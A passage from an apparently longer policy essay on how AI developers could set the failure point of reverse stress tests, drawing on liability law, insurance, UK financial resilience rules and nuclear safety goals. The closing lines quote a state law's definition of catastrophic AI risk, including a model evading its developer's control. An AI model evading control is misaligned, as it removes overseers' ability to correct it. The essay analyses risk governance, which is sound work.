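| **Firm's loss ($L$)** | **$100 billion** | **$50 billion** | **$100 billion** |
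| Endpoint: all equity lost | Found | Missed | Found |
| Endpoint: $1 trillion of outside harm | Ignored | Found | Found |

The firm-centred test misses B because the developer keeps half its equity. It finds A and C and records the same loss for both, although C does 100,000 times as much harm to other people. A accounts for 99.5% of the combined probability of A and C, so a board that asked for the most plausible route to failure would hear about A, the funding crisis.

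A firm-centred endpoint includes even the worst case, human extinction, because the firm would fail without customers and staff. But the test would record extinction as a loss of $100 billion, the same as a funding crisis, so the board could not tell from the result which deserved more attention. The two also require different precautions, since a developer can protect itself against a funding crisis by holding more cash and ordering fewer chips, but neither would prevent a pandemic.

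Anthropic's 2026 filing for its stock market listing has a similar problem. CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among many ordinary business risks. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that it covers little of the risk to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, whose shares would fall to zero in either an extinction or a bankruptcy.

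The results depend on the numbers used. B would wipe out the developer's equity if the developer paid at least 5.5% of the harm. Setting the endpoint at a loss of half the equity would also include B, along with many more ordinary business setbacks. If equity were $1 trillion, which is about what CBS News expects Anthropic to be worth, A would no longer ruin the developer but C still would. That is an improvement, although the test would still miss B, and a company ten times as large could presumably have a larger funding crisis too.

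The mismatch is clearest when each loss is multiplied by its probability, because the developer and the public then rank A, B and C in opposite orders. The developer's expected loss is $2 billion from A, $100 million from B and $10 million from C. The expected harm to outsiders is $10 million from A, $4 billion from B and $5 billion from C.

### The judgment-proof problem

Raising $a$ to 100% would not fix this, because the developer still couldn't lose more than $100 billion. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because both cost everything they have.

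This distorts two decisions. The first is whether to take up a dangerous activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because its own possible loss is so much smaller. The second is how much to spend on safety once the plant is running. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the total cost to society as

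$$x + p(x)\,h$$

where $x$ is the cost of taking care, $p(x)$ is the probability of an accident given that much care, and $h$ is the harm. The party responsible has assets $y$ and minimises a different sum:

$$x + p(x)\,\min(y, h)$$

Suppose that doubling the spending on safety always halves the probability of an accident, so that $p(x) = c/x$ for some constant $c$. The best amount to spend is then $\sqrt{cL}$, where $L$ is the amount at stake. A fully liable developer with $100 billion to lose would spend about 22% of the right amount on preventing a $2 trillion disaster, and about 4.5% of the right amount on preventing a $50 trillion one.

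For a real developer, the amount that deters the owners can differ a lot from the amount that victims could collect. The owners can lose the whole market value of their shares. But much of that value comes from hoped-for profits, which would disappear in a catastrophe, so victims would rely mainly on cash and other assets. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic became insolvent, its suppliers might well compete with the victims for what was left.

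### Strict liability and negligence

Under the negligence rule, which covers most accidents in American law, victims must show that the company was unreasonably careless. Strict liability removes this requirement. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to apply it to frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that the law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must compensate injured neighbours even after taking reasonable precautions.

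Strict liability would raise $a$, because victims would no longer lose cases for lack of proof that the developer was careless. If the developer in the example had to pay for all the harm, its loss, ignoring any gains, would equal the harm up to $100 billion. The cyberattacks in scenario B would then wipe out its equity, and the test would find them, which is a substantial improvement on the original result. But the developer's loss stops rising above $100 billion, and the funding crisis would still make up about 90% of the probability of failure.

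Shavell's analysis shows that a company with limited assets can take more care under the negligence rule than under strict liability, because proper care frees it from liability completely under negligence but only makes an accident less likely under strict liability. If doubling the spending on care halves the probability of an accident, proper care costs $\sqrt{ch}$, and the cheapest way to be negligent costs $2\sqrt{cy}$, including both the spending and the expected damages. Proper care is cheaper as long as the harm $h$ is less than four times the company's assets $y$. The developer with $100 billion would therefore take proper care against harms of up to $400 billion, compared with $100 billion under strict liability.

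Economists disagree about how general this is. Shavell assumed in 1986 that taking care requires effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence if care costs money. Safety mostly costs AI developers money, so this objection is relevant to them. But Shavell's later paper notes that money spent on care matters mainly because it would otherwise go to victims, an effect that is weaker when an accident is improbable. His original result therefore probably still holds for rare catastrophes.

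The negligence rule also requires a court to know what proper care would have been. Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as the standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most other tugboats had none either, but the court found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Identifying the precaution that would have stopped a new kind of AI accident is much harder, and Weil considers the need to prove negligence one of the main gaps in current law.

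Negligence is the worse rule for a reverse stress test, even where it leads developers to take more care, because a developer that believes it has taken proper care expects to pay nothing. It will therefore set $a$ to zero and find no loss to itself in any of the catastrophes.

### Punitive damages after a small accident

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He proposes that courts charge developers for this risk earlier, when their models cause smaller accidents that a court can handle. The developer would then pay punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) for the catastrophe it had risked.

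Suppose, as another invented example, that releasing a model creates a 0.01% chance of the $50 trillion pandemic. The same weakness creates a 10% chance of a small accident, such as a laboratory infection that doctors contain. The right punitive damages are

$$P = \frac{pH}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the catastrophe, $H$ is its harm, and $q$ is the probability of the small accident. The expected harm from the pandemic is $5 billion, so a court would charge $50 billion after the infection. The developer can afford that. Since it faces a 10% chance of paying $50 billion, its expected payment is $5 billion, the same as the harm it expects to impose on others. It has the right incentive even though nobody could ever collect $50 trillion from it.

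This form of liability covers larger harms than any other. If a firm has $100 billion in equity and a 10% chance of causing a small accident, it can make the firm bear up to $10 billion of expected harm. That equals the expected harm from a 0.01% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe.

The mechanism fails when small accidents are too rare. If the chance of one is 5%, the damages in the example come to $100 billion and use up all the developer's equity. Below 5%, the damages exceed its equity and the developer is judgment-proof again. If the catastrophe happens without an earlier accident, there is no case in which a court could have awarded the damages.

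Developers could also make small accidents rarer without making the catastrophe much less likely. A filter that stops careless amateurs might prevent most minor incidents but barely slow down a skilled terrorist. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate these warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He wants courts to give heavy weight to how closely the catastrophic risk rises and falls with the risk of a particular small harm, so that a developer saves more by fixing the weakness they share.

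This seems right in theory, but a court would find it very difficult to apply because it would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. An estimate ten times too high or too low would produce damages of $500 billion or $5 billion instead of $50 billion. Current American law also restricts punitive damages heavily, so courts or legislatures would have to change it first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central policy problem directly. His reply is strongest for the middle range of harms, where accidents happen often enough for courts to learn from them.

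Even with perfect punitive damages, a firm-centred test might identify no failure. In the example, a small accident costs the developer $50 billion, which is only half its equity.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against the harm they might do. Weil now includes this in his framework. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk he gave that February, described insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

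Shavell's 2005 paper explains why compulsory liability insurance can help. Someone with assets of $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm has an expected liability of only $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of about $5,000. Reducing the probability of harm by a tenth of a percentage point would save them $100 without insurance, but $500 in premiums with it. This works only if the insurer can see how careful they are. Otherwise, insurance weakens their incentive to be careful. In an example from Shavell's first paper, a utility with $200 million of its own money at stake might pay for better training and more frequent inspections, but stop once it has to carry a $1 billion policy whose premium doesn't depend on those precautions.

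Insurers can observe some of what developers do. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations that test how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. These tests probably measure everyday errors better than they measure the chance of a pandemic.

The larger difficulty is that insurers have very little cover to sell. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of the specialist insurer Testudo said that the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, relays an estimate from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but not thousands of claims at once from a failure in a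 widely used model.

A $500 million policy would increase the money available to Anthropic's victims by about 0.4%, if the company really has $131 billion on hand. Compulsory insurance normally backs a party with little money, such as a teenage driver, with an insurer that has much more. The largest AI developers would have more money than the insurers backing them. Compulsory insurance could still be useful for a small developer with few assets, but only for harms in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

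Anthropic made the same point to investors in its IPO filing, warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to insure a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not fully pay for even a much smaller loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

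### What insurers exclude

Most insurance that now covers AI was not written with AI in mind. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. Insurers have begun to remove this coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

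The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, with an exclusion for any claim arising from the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its own. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) also notes that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies, as when product liability insurance covers injuries from a self-driving car.

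Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction, and several now explicitly cover security failures and fraud involving AI, but the cover is often limited. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some of these insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once. Cyber policies also usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* reports. A pandemic or an attack on a power grid would fall under several of these exclusions.

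Many of the exclusions apply to businesses that use AI rather than to its developers, but they could still affect developers. A hospital with no cover for a wrong AI diagnosis has more reason to seek the money from whoever built the model. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate some of its business partners or customers without an upper limit. Such promises can increase $a$, but the developer still cannot pay more than it has.

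Some industry officials want the federal government to cover losses above a certain level. That would help victims, but taxpayers would bear the largest losses and the developer's share would shrink. If a developer counted on such a guarantee in its reverse stress test, which the ECB forbade its banks to do, it would find even fewer catastrophes.

Insurers might still help estimate harm they can't afford to cover. Under the American terrorism insurance programme, they must calculate their losses from attacks that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium through Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. The paper proposes that one team write detailed AI catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Carpenter (2026),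 in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, urges the government to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise could supply some of the numbers that Weil's punitive damages require, but an insurer estimating its own losses would leave out harm to people without a policy.

### Nuclear liability pools

The American nuclear industry has dealt with a similar shortage of insurance since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act set up a two-layer system. Each operator buys commercial insurance for its own site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor. The two layers together have totaled roughly $16 billion in recent years. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the harm from an accident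 can exceed it.

Members of an insurance pool have a reason to watch one another because they help pay for each other's accidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned jointly by the frontier AI companies. The insurer would enforce safety standards, review incidents and fund safety research. If companies took the reviews seriously, the reviews could be worth more than the money in the pool.

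If five developers each pledged their entire equity of $100 billion to a shared pool, it would cover only a quarter of the harm in scenario B and 1% in scenario C. Even this is optimistic, because a catastrophe at one developer would probably reduce the value of all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident reduced the value of companies that owned other nuclear plants.

Copying the liability cap would make a firm-centred test worse. If liability were capped at $16 billion, the developer in the example could not lose more than that through lawsuits, whatever it did. The pandemic would then no longer wipe out its equity, and the test would find only the funding crisis.

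### Losing the licence to operate

A regulator could threaten to close a developer instead of making it pay for the harm. American developers need no federal licence to train or release a model, so Congress would first have to create one. If the regulator then revoked the licence of any developer responsible for $1 trillion in harm, the developer would lose everything in both B and C, whatever share of the damages it had to pay. The penalty would not depend on victims winning in court, and the developer could not offset it with extra sales of defensive tools, because it could no longer sell anything.

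This is the simplest way to make a firm-centred test include large external harms. But the regulator has to define those harms first, so the developer's test would in effect use an external endpoint set by law. The penalty is the same for $1 trillion of harm as for $50 trillion, and no larger than the loss from a funding crisis, so the developer's incentives would remain too weak. The threat also might not be credible if the government depended on the developer's models as California depended on PG&E.

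A regulator could also revoke the licence for dangerous conduct before anyone was harmed, which could prevent harm of any size. But this is ordinary safety regulation, and Shavell points out that such regulation is only as good as the authority's ability to write suitable rules.

Criminal penalties also avoid the limit on equity, because a manager can go to prison however little money the company has left. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested a milder form of personal pressure. Executives usually have insurance against lawsuits over their decisions, and Sacks thinks an insurer could sometimes refuse to pay if someone had reported the safety problem internally. Both would frighten managers more than a fine that the shareholders pay. But a prison sentence is not a financial loss to the firm, so it would not appear in the formula.

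### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

Damages can be awarded only if a court, a claimant and a defendant still exist. None of these would exist after human extinction, and a collapse of government could remove the court while many victims were still alive. In less extreme cases, victims might never learn that an AI model had contributed to their injury, or might be unable to show whose model it was. The developer would then pay for none of the harm, even under strict liability.

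Compulsory insurance does not solve this, although the developer pays the premium in advance. A competitive insurer charges roughly what it expects to pay out. It would pay nothing after extinction, so the fair premium for that risk is zero. Bloomberg Law says that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilizational scale.

The government could instead collect a fee in advance, equal to the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the harm, much like the tax that Acharya and colleagues proposed for banks. This fee would not depend on anyone surviving to make a claim. If the probabilities in the invented example are annual, the fee for scenario C would be $5 billion a year. The developer would save money by making the pandemic less likely, provided the fee fell as the risk did. But $5 billion a year is an ordinary business cost for a company with $100 billion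 in equity, so a test that defined failure as the loss of all its equity would not flag the fee. To set the fee, the government would have to decide which harms to the public count and work out how they could happen, which is most of the work of a reverse stress test with an external endpoint.

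## Rules that already place the failure point outside the firm

Since March 2022, British banks, insurers and many other financial firms have had to decide how much harm to outsiders is too much. The rules cover operational disruption, such as a computer failure that stops people from paying their rent. They come from two regulators, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and keeps markets orderly. A firm first lists the important business services that outsiders depend on, such as paying insurance claims or giving customers access to their accounts. It then sets an impact tolerance for each service, which is the maximum tolerable disruption to it.

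### Impact tolerances

The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) sets the tolerance at the first point where a disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or a risk to market integrity. When firms asked what "intolerable" meant, the FCA declined to define it because it expected the answer to vary between firms, but described it as harm from which consumers cannot easily recover. A firm that can't restore a client to the correct financial position after an outage has caused intolerable harm. Under the Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2021), a guide for insurers, a customer who has lost no money and received compensation has suffered only an inconvenience, even if they are still unhappy.

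The FCA also tells firms to consider their own financial losses and damage to their reputation, but only where these could harm consumers or the financial system. A firm-centred test does the reverse, counting harm to outsiders only when it hurts the firm.

The failure point in the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/21 is only partly outside the firm. The tolerance is the point where further disruption would put the firm's own safety and soundness at risk. Insurers must also consider their policyholders, and firms that meet certain criteria must consider the financial stability of the UK. In the PRA's example, a firm holds securities for small asset managers. After six hours of disruption, its customers have trouble settling their trades and may suffer harm. After eight hours, the damage to its reputation threatens its soundness. A test that started from the threat to the firm would leave out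 the two hours before it, when customers may already be suffering harm.

The firm sets each tolerance, and its board must approve it. Every tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm can add other measures, such as the volume of failed transactions. The PRA suggests that the firm assume an outage of a certain length, judge the consequences, and lengthen the outage until they become unacceptable. While setting the tolerance, the firm should ignore what might cause the disruption and how likely that is. Doing the same in a reverse stress test is useful because the firm then can't call an outcome tolerable just because it seems unlikely.

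However, each tolerance applies to a single disruption, so a bank whose app failed for five hours every week could stay within a six-hour tolerance indefinitely.

To test their tolerances, firms start with "severe but plausible" scenarios and ask whether they could restore the service in time. According to the Investment Association's *Scenario Testing* (2021), a guide for asset managers, the FCA wants firms to consider corrupted data, the loss of key people or premises, failures at suppliers, disruption at other market participants and the loss of technology. The guide adds that some earlier testing had concentrated on harm to the firm and the wider market. Firms must also include scenarios in which they expect to exceed the tolerance. Their boards then judge whether the breach is acceptable and explain their reasoning to supervisors. This is close to a reverse stress test, in which a firm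 would start at the six-hour mark and search for events that could take it there.

Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. A year later, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) praised their progress and described investments in protected backups and standby data centres, but acknowledged that many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier. These scenarios are realistic, since Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare all had outages in 2025. Placing the failure point outside the firm seems to have changed what firms spend money on, but it has not made them able to withstand the worst cases.

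In December 2022 the regulators fined the bank TSB £48.65 million over a botched move to a new computer system in 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts. They had to rely on older rules because impact tolerances did not exist then. Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* explains that from March 2027 firms will have to report serious incidents to the regulators, usually within 24 hours, but not near misses. Leaving out near misses is reasonable for computer outages, which happen often enough for everyone to learn from the real ones, but near misses may be the only evidence available for a catastrophe that has never happened.

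These rules depend on the firm knowing whom it could harm. The PRA expects the users of a service to be identifiable, and the FCA's rules cover people who buy the firm's services or otherwise depend on them. Harm to people with no connection to the firm counts only if the wider financial system is at risk.

### Capital to cover harm to clients

The FCA applies a related idea to the capital of investment firms, such as asset managers and brokers. Since January 2022, Chapter 7 of MIFIDPRU, its financial rulebook for these firms, has required them to identify the material harms they could cause to clients, markets and themselves, whether by running the business or by closing it. A firm reduces these harms where it can, then works out how much capital and cash it needs to deal with the rest.

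The firm makes the first estimate, but a formula sets a minimum. For larger asset managers, one component of the formula is 0.02% of the assets they manage, or £2 million for every £10 billion. The FCA reviews the estimates and can demand more. In 2023, it examined how firms were applying the new process and found weaknesses in their estimates of the cash they would need and in their wind-down plans.

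*Operational resilience* (2025), by the consultancy WTW, compares this process with an impact tolerance in an invented example. An asset manager expects to restore its client app within eight hours of an attack and has set a tolerance of two days. Using a stress test, it estimates that a week-long outage would cost £30 million. WTW argues that a time limit alone gives too little information about how costly a long disruption becomes. The two measures complement each other, since the tolerance marks the point at which clients are in serious trouble and the capital helps the firm cope if the trouble continues.

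A capital requirement works only for harm that money can repair. The asset manager could use its £30 million to compensate clients for missed trades. An AI developer could not set aside enough money to compensate the victims of a pandemic, but listing a pandemic among its possible harms would at least force it to consider those victims before it calculated its own losses.

### Limits for the whole financial system

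A firm is badly placed to judge when its disruption starts to harm the wider financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) explains that the system may not be resilient even if each firm is. Many firms rely on the same few suppliers, one cyberattack can hit several at once, and an outage at one firm can cause a wider loss of confidence.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which is responsible for the stability of the whole system, has therefore set one limit itself. Even in a severe but plausible scenario, the financial system should be able to complete critical payments on the day they are due. The FPC has considered similar limits for other vital services, but payments were the only service with one when the Bank published its 2024 report.

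The Bank has tested this limit with hypothetical cyberattacks. In 2022 firms worked through an attack that corrupted data in a retail payment system. The Bank of England's *Thematic findings from the 2022 Cyber Stress Test* describes this as a voluntary desktop exercise with no pass or fail result. A second voluntary test, in 2024, involved a suspected attack on the settlement of transactions. The participants had mature methods for modelling scenarios, but Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that they lacked a comprehensive understanding of the FPC's limit and of how a disruption could lead to financial instability. If these firms struggled to trace how disruption to their own systems could harm the wider economy, AI developers will probably find it at least as hard.

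In the first test, the Bank also looked at what might happen if firms missed the deadline because their data was corrupt. Meeting a deadline is not always best for the public. The PRA says a firm can do more damage by continuing a service than by suspending it, for example when it can no longer trust the data. Whoever sets an endpoint should check that the quickest way to avoid it doesn't cause worse harm.

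The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, has proposed a more general version. Its *Advancing macroprudential tools for cyber resilience* (2023) defines a systemic impact tolerance objective as the point at which a disruption exceeds what the financial system can tolerate. Beyond that point, a cyber incident threatens financial stability. Public authorities would set a separate objective for each key economic function, such as payments, based on how severe the disruption is and how long it lasts.

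The ESRB admits that nobody knows where the true breaking point is. Its later slides, *Systemic Cyber Risk*, note that no cyber incident has yet been truly systemic, so there is no record from which to estimate the breaking point. The ESRB expects the objectives to involve "a large element of educated guesswork" and wants authorities to set them conservatively, use simple measures and revise them periodically. Authorities would also set lower thresholds for raising an alert or intervening, because a cyber incident can accelerate as it spreads.

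The ESRB left open which authority should be responsible for an objective and who should update it. Its approach is still a proposal for authorities to develop, with far less practical experience behind it than the British tolerances. But it shows that a regulator can choose a usable external endpoint without knowing exactly where disaster begins, as long as the regulator admits that the number is a guess.

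### Nuclear safety goals

Nuclear regulators deal with accidents that are much rarer and could be much deadlier. In August 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, published a policy statement with two safety goals. The first is that people living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

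The NRC set numerical limits for these goals. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying soon after all other kinds of accident. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. The goals don't mention the owner's finances, so a plant that ruined its owner without endangering the neighbours would meet them.

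These risks are too small to check by counting deaths. The first goal allows an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year, which among 10,000 neighbours would mean one expected death in 200 years. The NRC therefore uses two surrogate endpoints that come earlier in an accident. One is core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt. The other is a large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

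Engineers estimate the frequency of core damage from the ways in which a plant can fail. Suppose, for instance, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years. Its backup generators all fail to start in one of 1,000 such cases, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. This sequence leads to core damage with a frequency of

$$0.05 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.000005$$

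per year, or once in 200,000 years. The engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can identify. They then estimate how often the containment building would also fail, and finally how many people the radiation would reach:

$$R = f_{CD} \times P(\text{release} \mid \text{core damage}) \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{release})$$

$R$ is a neighbour's yearly risk of early death and $f_{CD}$ is the yearly frequency of core damage. The product of the first two factors is the frequency of a large early release.

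With a pessimistic estimate of the last factor, the NRC's staff could work out how rare the surrogate events had to be to meet the health goals. The approximate figures are:

| | Early death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **People considered** | Within 1 mile | Within 10 miles |
| **Risk from other causes, per year** | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| **Added risk the goal allows (0.1%)** | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
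| **Surrogate endpoint** | Large early release | Core damage |
| **Limit for the surrogate, per reactor per year** | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Chance that the event kills a given neighbour** | 3% | 0.4% |
| **Resulting added risk** | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

A plant that stays within the surrogate limits should therefore meet both health goals, by a factor of about five for cancer but less than two for early death.

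The goals guide the NRC's own decisions, and a plant doesn't have to meet them to keep its licence. The surrogates have more direct effects. When an owner wants to change a plant's licence, it can submit a calculation of how the change would affect the risk. Under guidance from 1998, the NRC will generally consider a change that increases the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in 1 million per year. It will consider a larger increase, up to 1 in 100,000 per year, only if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000 per year. The NRC set these limits and can reject the request.

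### When a surrogate is good enough

A surrogate endpoint is useful if people can measure it sooner or more reliably than the harm, and if making it rarer dependably makes the harm rarer.

Medicine has a notorious example of a surrogate that failed. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its full results in 1991, two of these drugs suppressed the beats but were dangerous in another way. Of the 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

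Core damage is a better surrogate because engineers understand the physical steps between it and a death outside the plant. Most of a reactor's radioactive material stays inside the fuel unless the fuel is damaged. But core damage does not always harm the public. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted but the containment held. The public could also be harmed without core damage, for example if used fuel in a storage pool overheated.

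Regulators can also roughly compare the surrogate with experience. At least five commercial power reactors have suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, which gives a frequency of about 1 in 4,000 a year, more than twice the NRC's limit. This is a reason to be cautious about calculations that put the risk at a modern plant far below 1 in 10,000 a year. The comparison is too crude to show that American plants exceed the limit, because it includes a Soviet design that the NRC would never have licensed and counts three accidents caused by the same tsunami separately.

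Core damage has another advantage as a surrogate: it destroys an expensive reactor, so the owner wants to avoid it even if they care nothing about the neighbours. A surrogate for AI might not have this advantage. For example, if the surrogate were a dangerous capability, such as skill at finding security flaws, customers might be paying for that capability.

### What the health goals missed at Fukushima

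In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Nobody died of radiation sickness, and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation does not expect a detectable increase in cancer. The accident was surprisingly mild if judged only by the kinds of harm in the NRC's health goals.

More than 150,000 people left their homes, and some never returned. The Japanese authorities attribute over 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardships of the disaster and its aftermath, many of them among elderly evacuees. The accident also contaminated farmland and emptied whole towns. Almost none of this would count under the health goals, which cover only deaths caused by accidental radiation. Evacuation enters the calculation only as a benefit, because a faster evacuation lowers neighbours' exposure and therefore the calculated risk, while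 any harm to the evacuees is left out.

The surrogate for early deaths has a similar weakness. The largest releases at Fukushima came on 15 March, after most people within 20 kilometres had already left, so the accident might not count as a large *early* release. Core damage is a cruder surrogate, but it would have registered at three reactors, and in this case it captured the disaster better than the health goals it stands in for.

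The nuclear engineers Richard Denning and Vinod Mubayi made the general criticism in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2017. They agreed that the health risk to any one person living near a reactor is very small, but argued that the main damage from an accident is contaminated land, long-term relocation and lost production. They compared the cost of reactor accidents with the cost of hurricanes and other disruptive events, and discussed a possible new goal for limiting harm to society.

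The NRC has not adopted such a goal. In 2012 its staff asked the commissioners whether economic consequences such as contaminated land should have a larger role, and in 2013 the commissioners decided to improve the existing guidance on costs and benefits instead. When the NRC weighs the cost of a new safety rule, it counts contaminated land as property damage, alongside other costs, but no amount of contaminated land breaches a safety goal.

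Tokyo Electric Power, the plant's owner, went on supplying electricity after the disaster, as PG&E did. The Japanese state took control of the company in 2012.

### What an AI developer would lack

The nuclear goals and the British tolerances both start from a group of people that someone can identify in advance. A bank knows its customers, and a nuclear plant's neighbours live within ten miles of it. A pandemic that began with help from an AI model could kill people who have no connection to the developer and whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

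Extending the neighbourhood to the whole world doesn't solve this. If everyone on Earth were a neighbour, an added risk of 2 in 1 million per year would mean about 16,000 expected deaths a year. That could mean 16,000 separate deaths every year, or a 1 in 500,000 chance each year that everybody dies. The average individual's risk is the same in both cases, so a limit on that risk would permit both or neither. For an AI developer, the endpoint would have to specify how many people a single event harms and how much risk each of them bears.

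Regulators can count deaths, hours without electricity or money lost, and several of these measures would work as an endpoint for an AI catastrophe. Other outcomes, such as a gradual loss of control over important decisions, have no obvious unit. Fukushima shows the danger of responding by counting only what is easy to count. A developer that defined catastrophe only in deaths could overlook an attack that killed relatively few people but left a country without a functioning government.

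The causal chain is even harder to quantify. Engineers can work out how often a reactor pump fails because the reactor's design is fixed and thousands of similar pumps have run for decades. AI developers replace their models within months, and much of the danger depends on how other people use them. The NRC faced a small version of this problem in 1986, when it left sabotage out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. A developer that did the same would have to leave out terrorists and criminal hackers, who are behind many of the scenarios that matter most. The ESRB's approach seems more suitable. A developer, or better a public authority, could set a cautious endpoint by judgement and revise it as evidence arrived, without claiming to know the probability of reaching it.

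If the endpoint is left to judgement alone, the developer can choose one it will never have to worry about. Supervisors check the results in British finance, yet in PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience*, a Bank of England official says she expects payment systems to involve their participants and the wider market more when they set their tolerances. The FCA can fine a bank that neglects its customers, and the NRC can shut down a reactor, but no comparable authority enforces an external endpoint that a developer sets for itself. The developer could loosen it as soon as it became expensive to respect.

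## How AI laws and company frameworks define catastrophic harm

Laws limit AI developers' freedom to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Three American states define it with numerical thresholds, the European Union has a legal definition without numbers, and several developers have published their own definitions. None of these were written for a reverse stress test, but they all describe harm that can affect people outside the developer, so each could serve as an external endpoint.

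### The threshold in California, New York and Illinois

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

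- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

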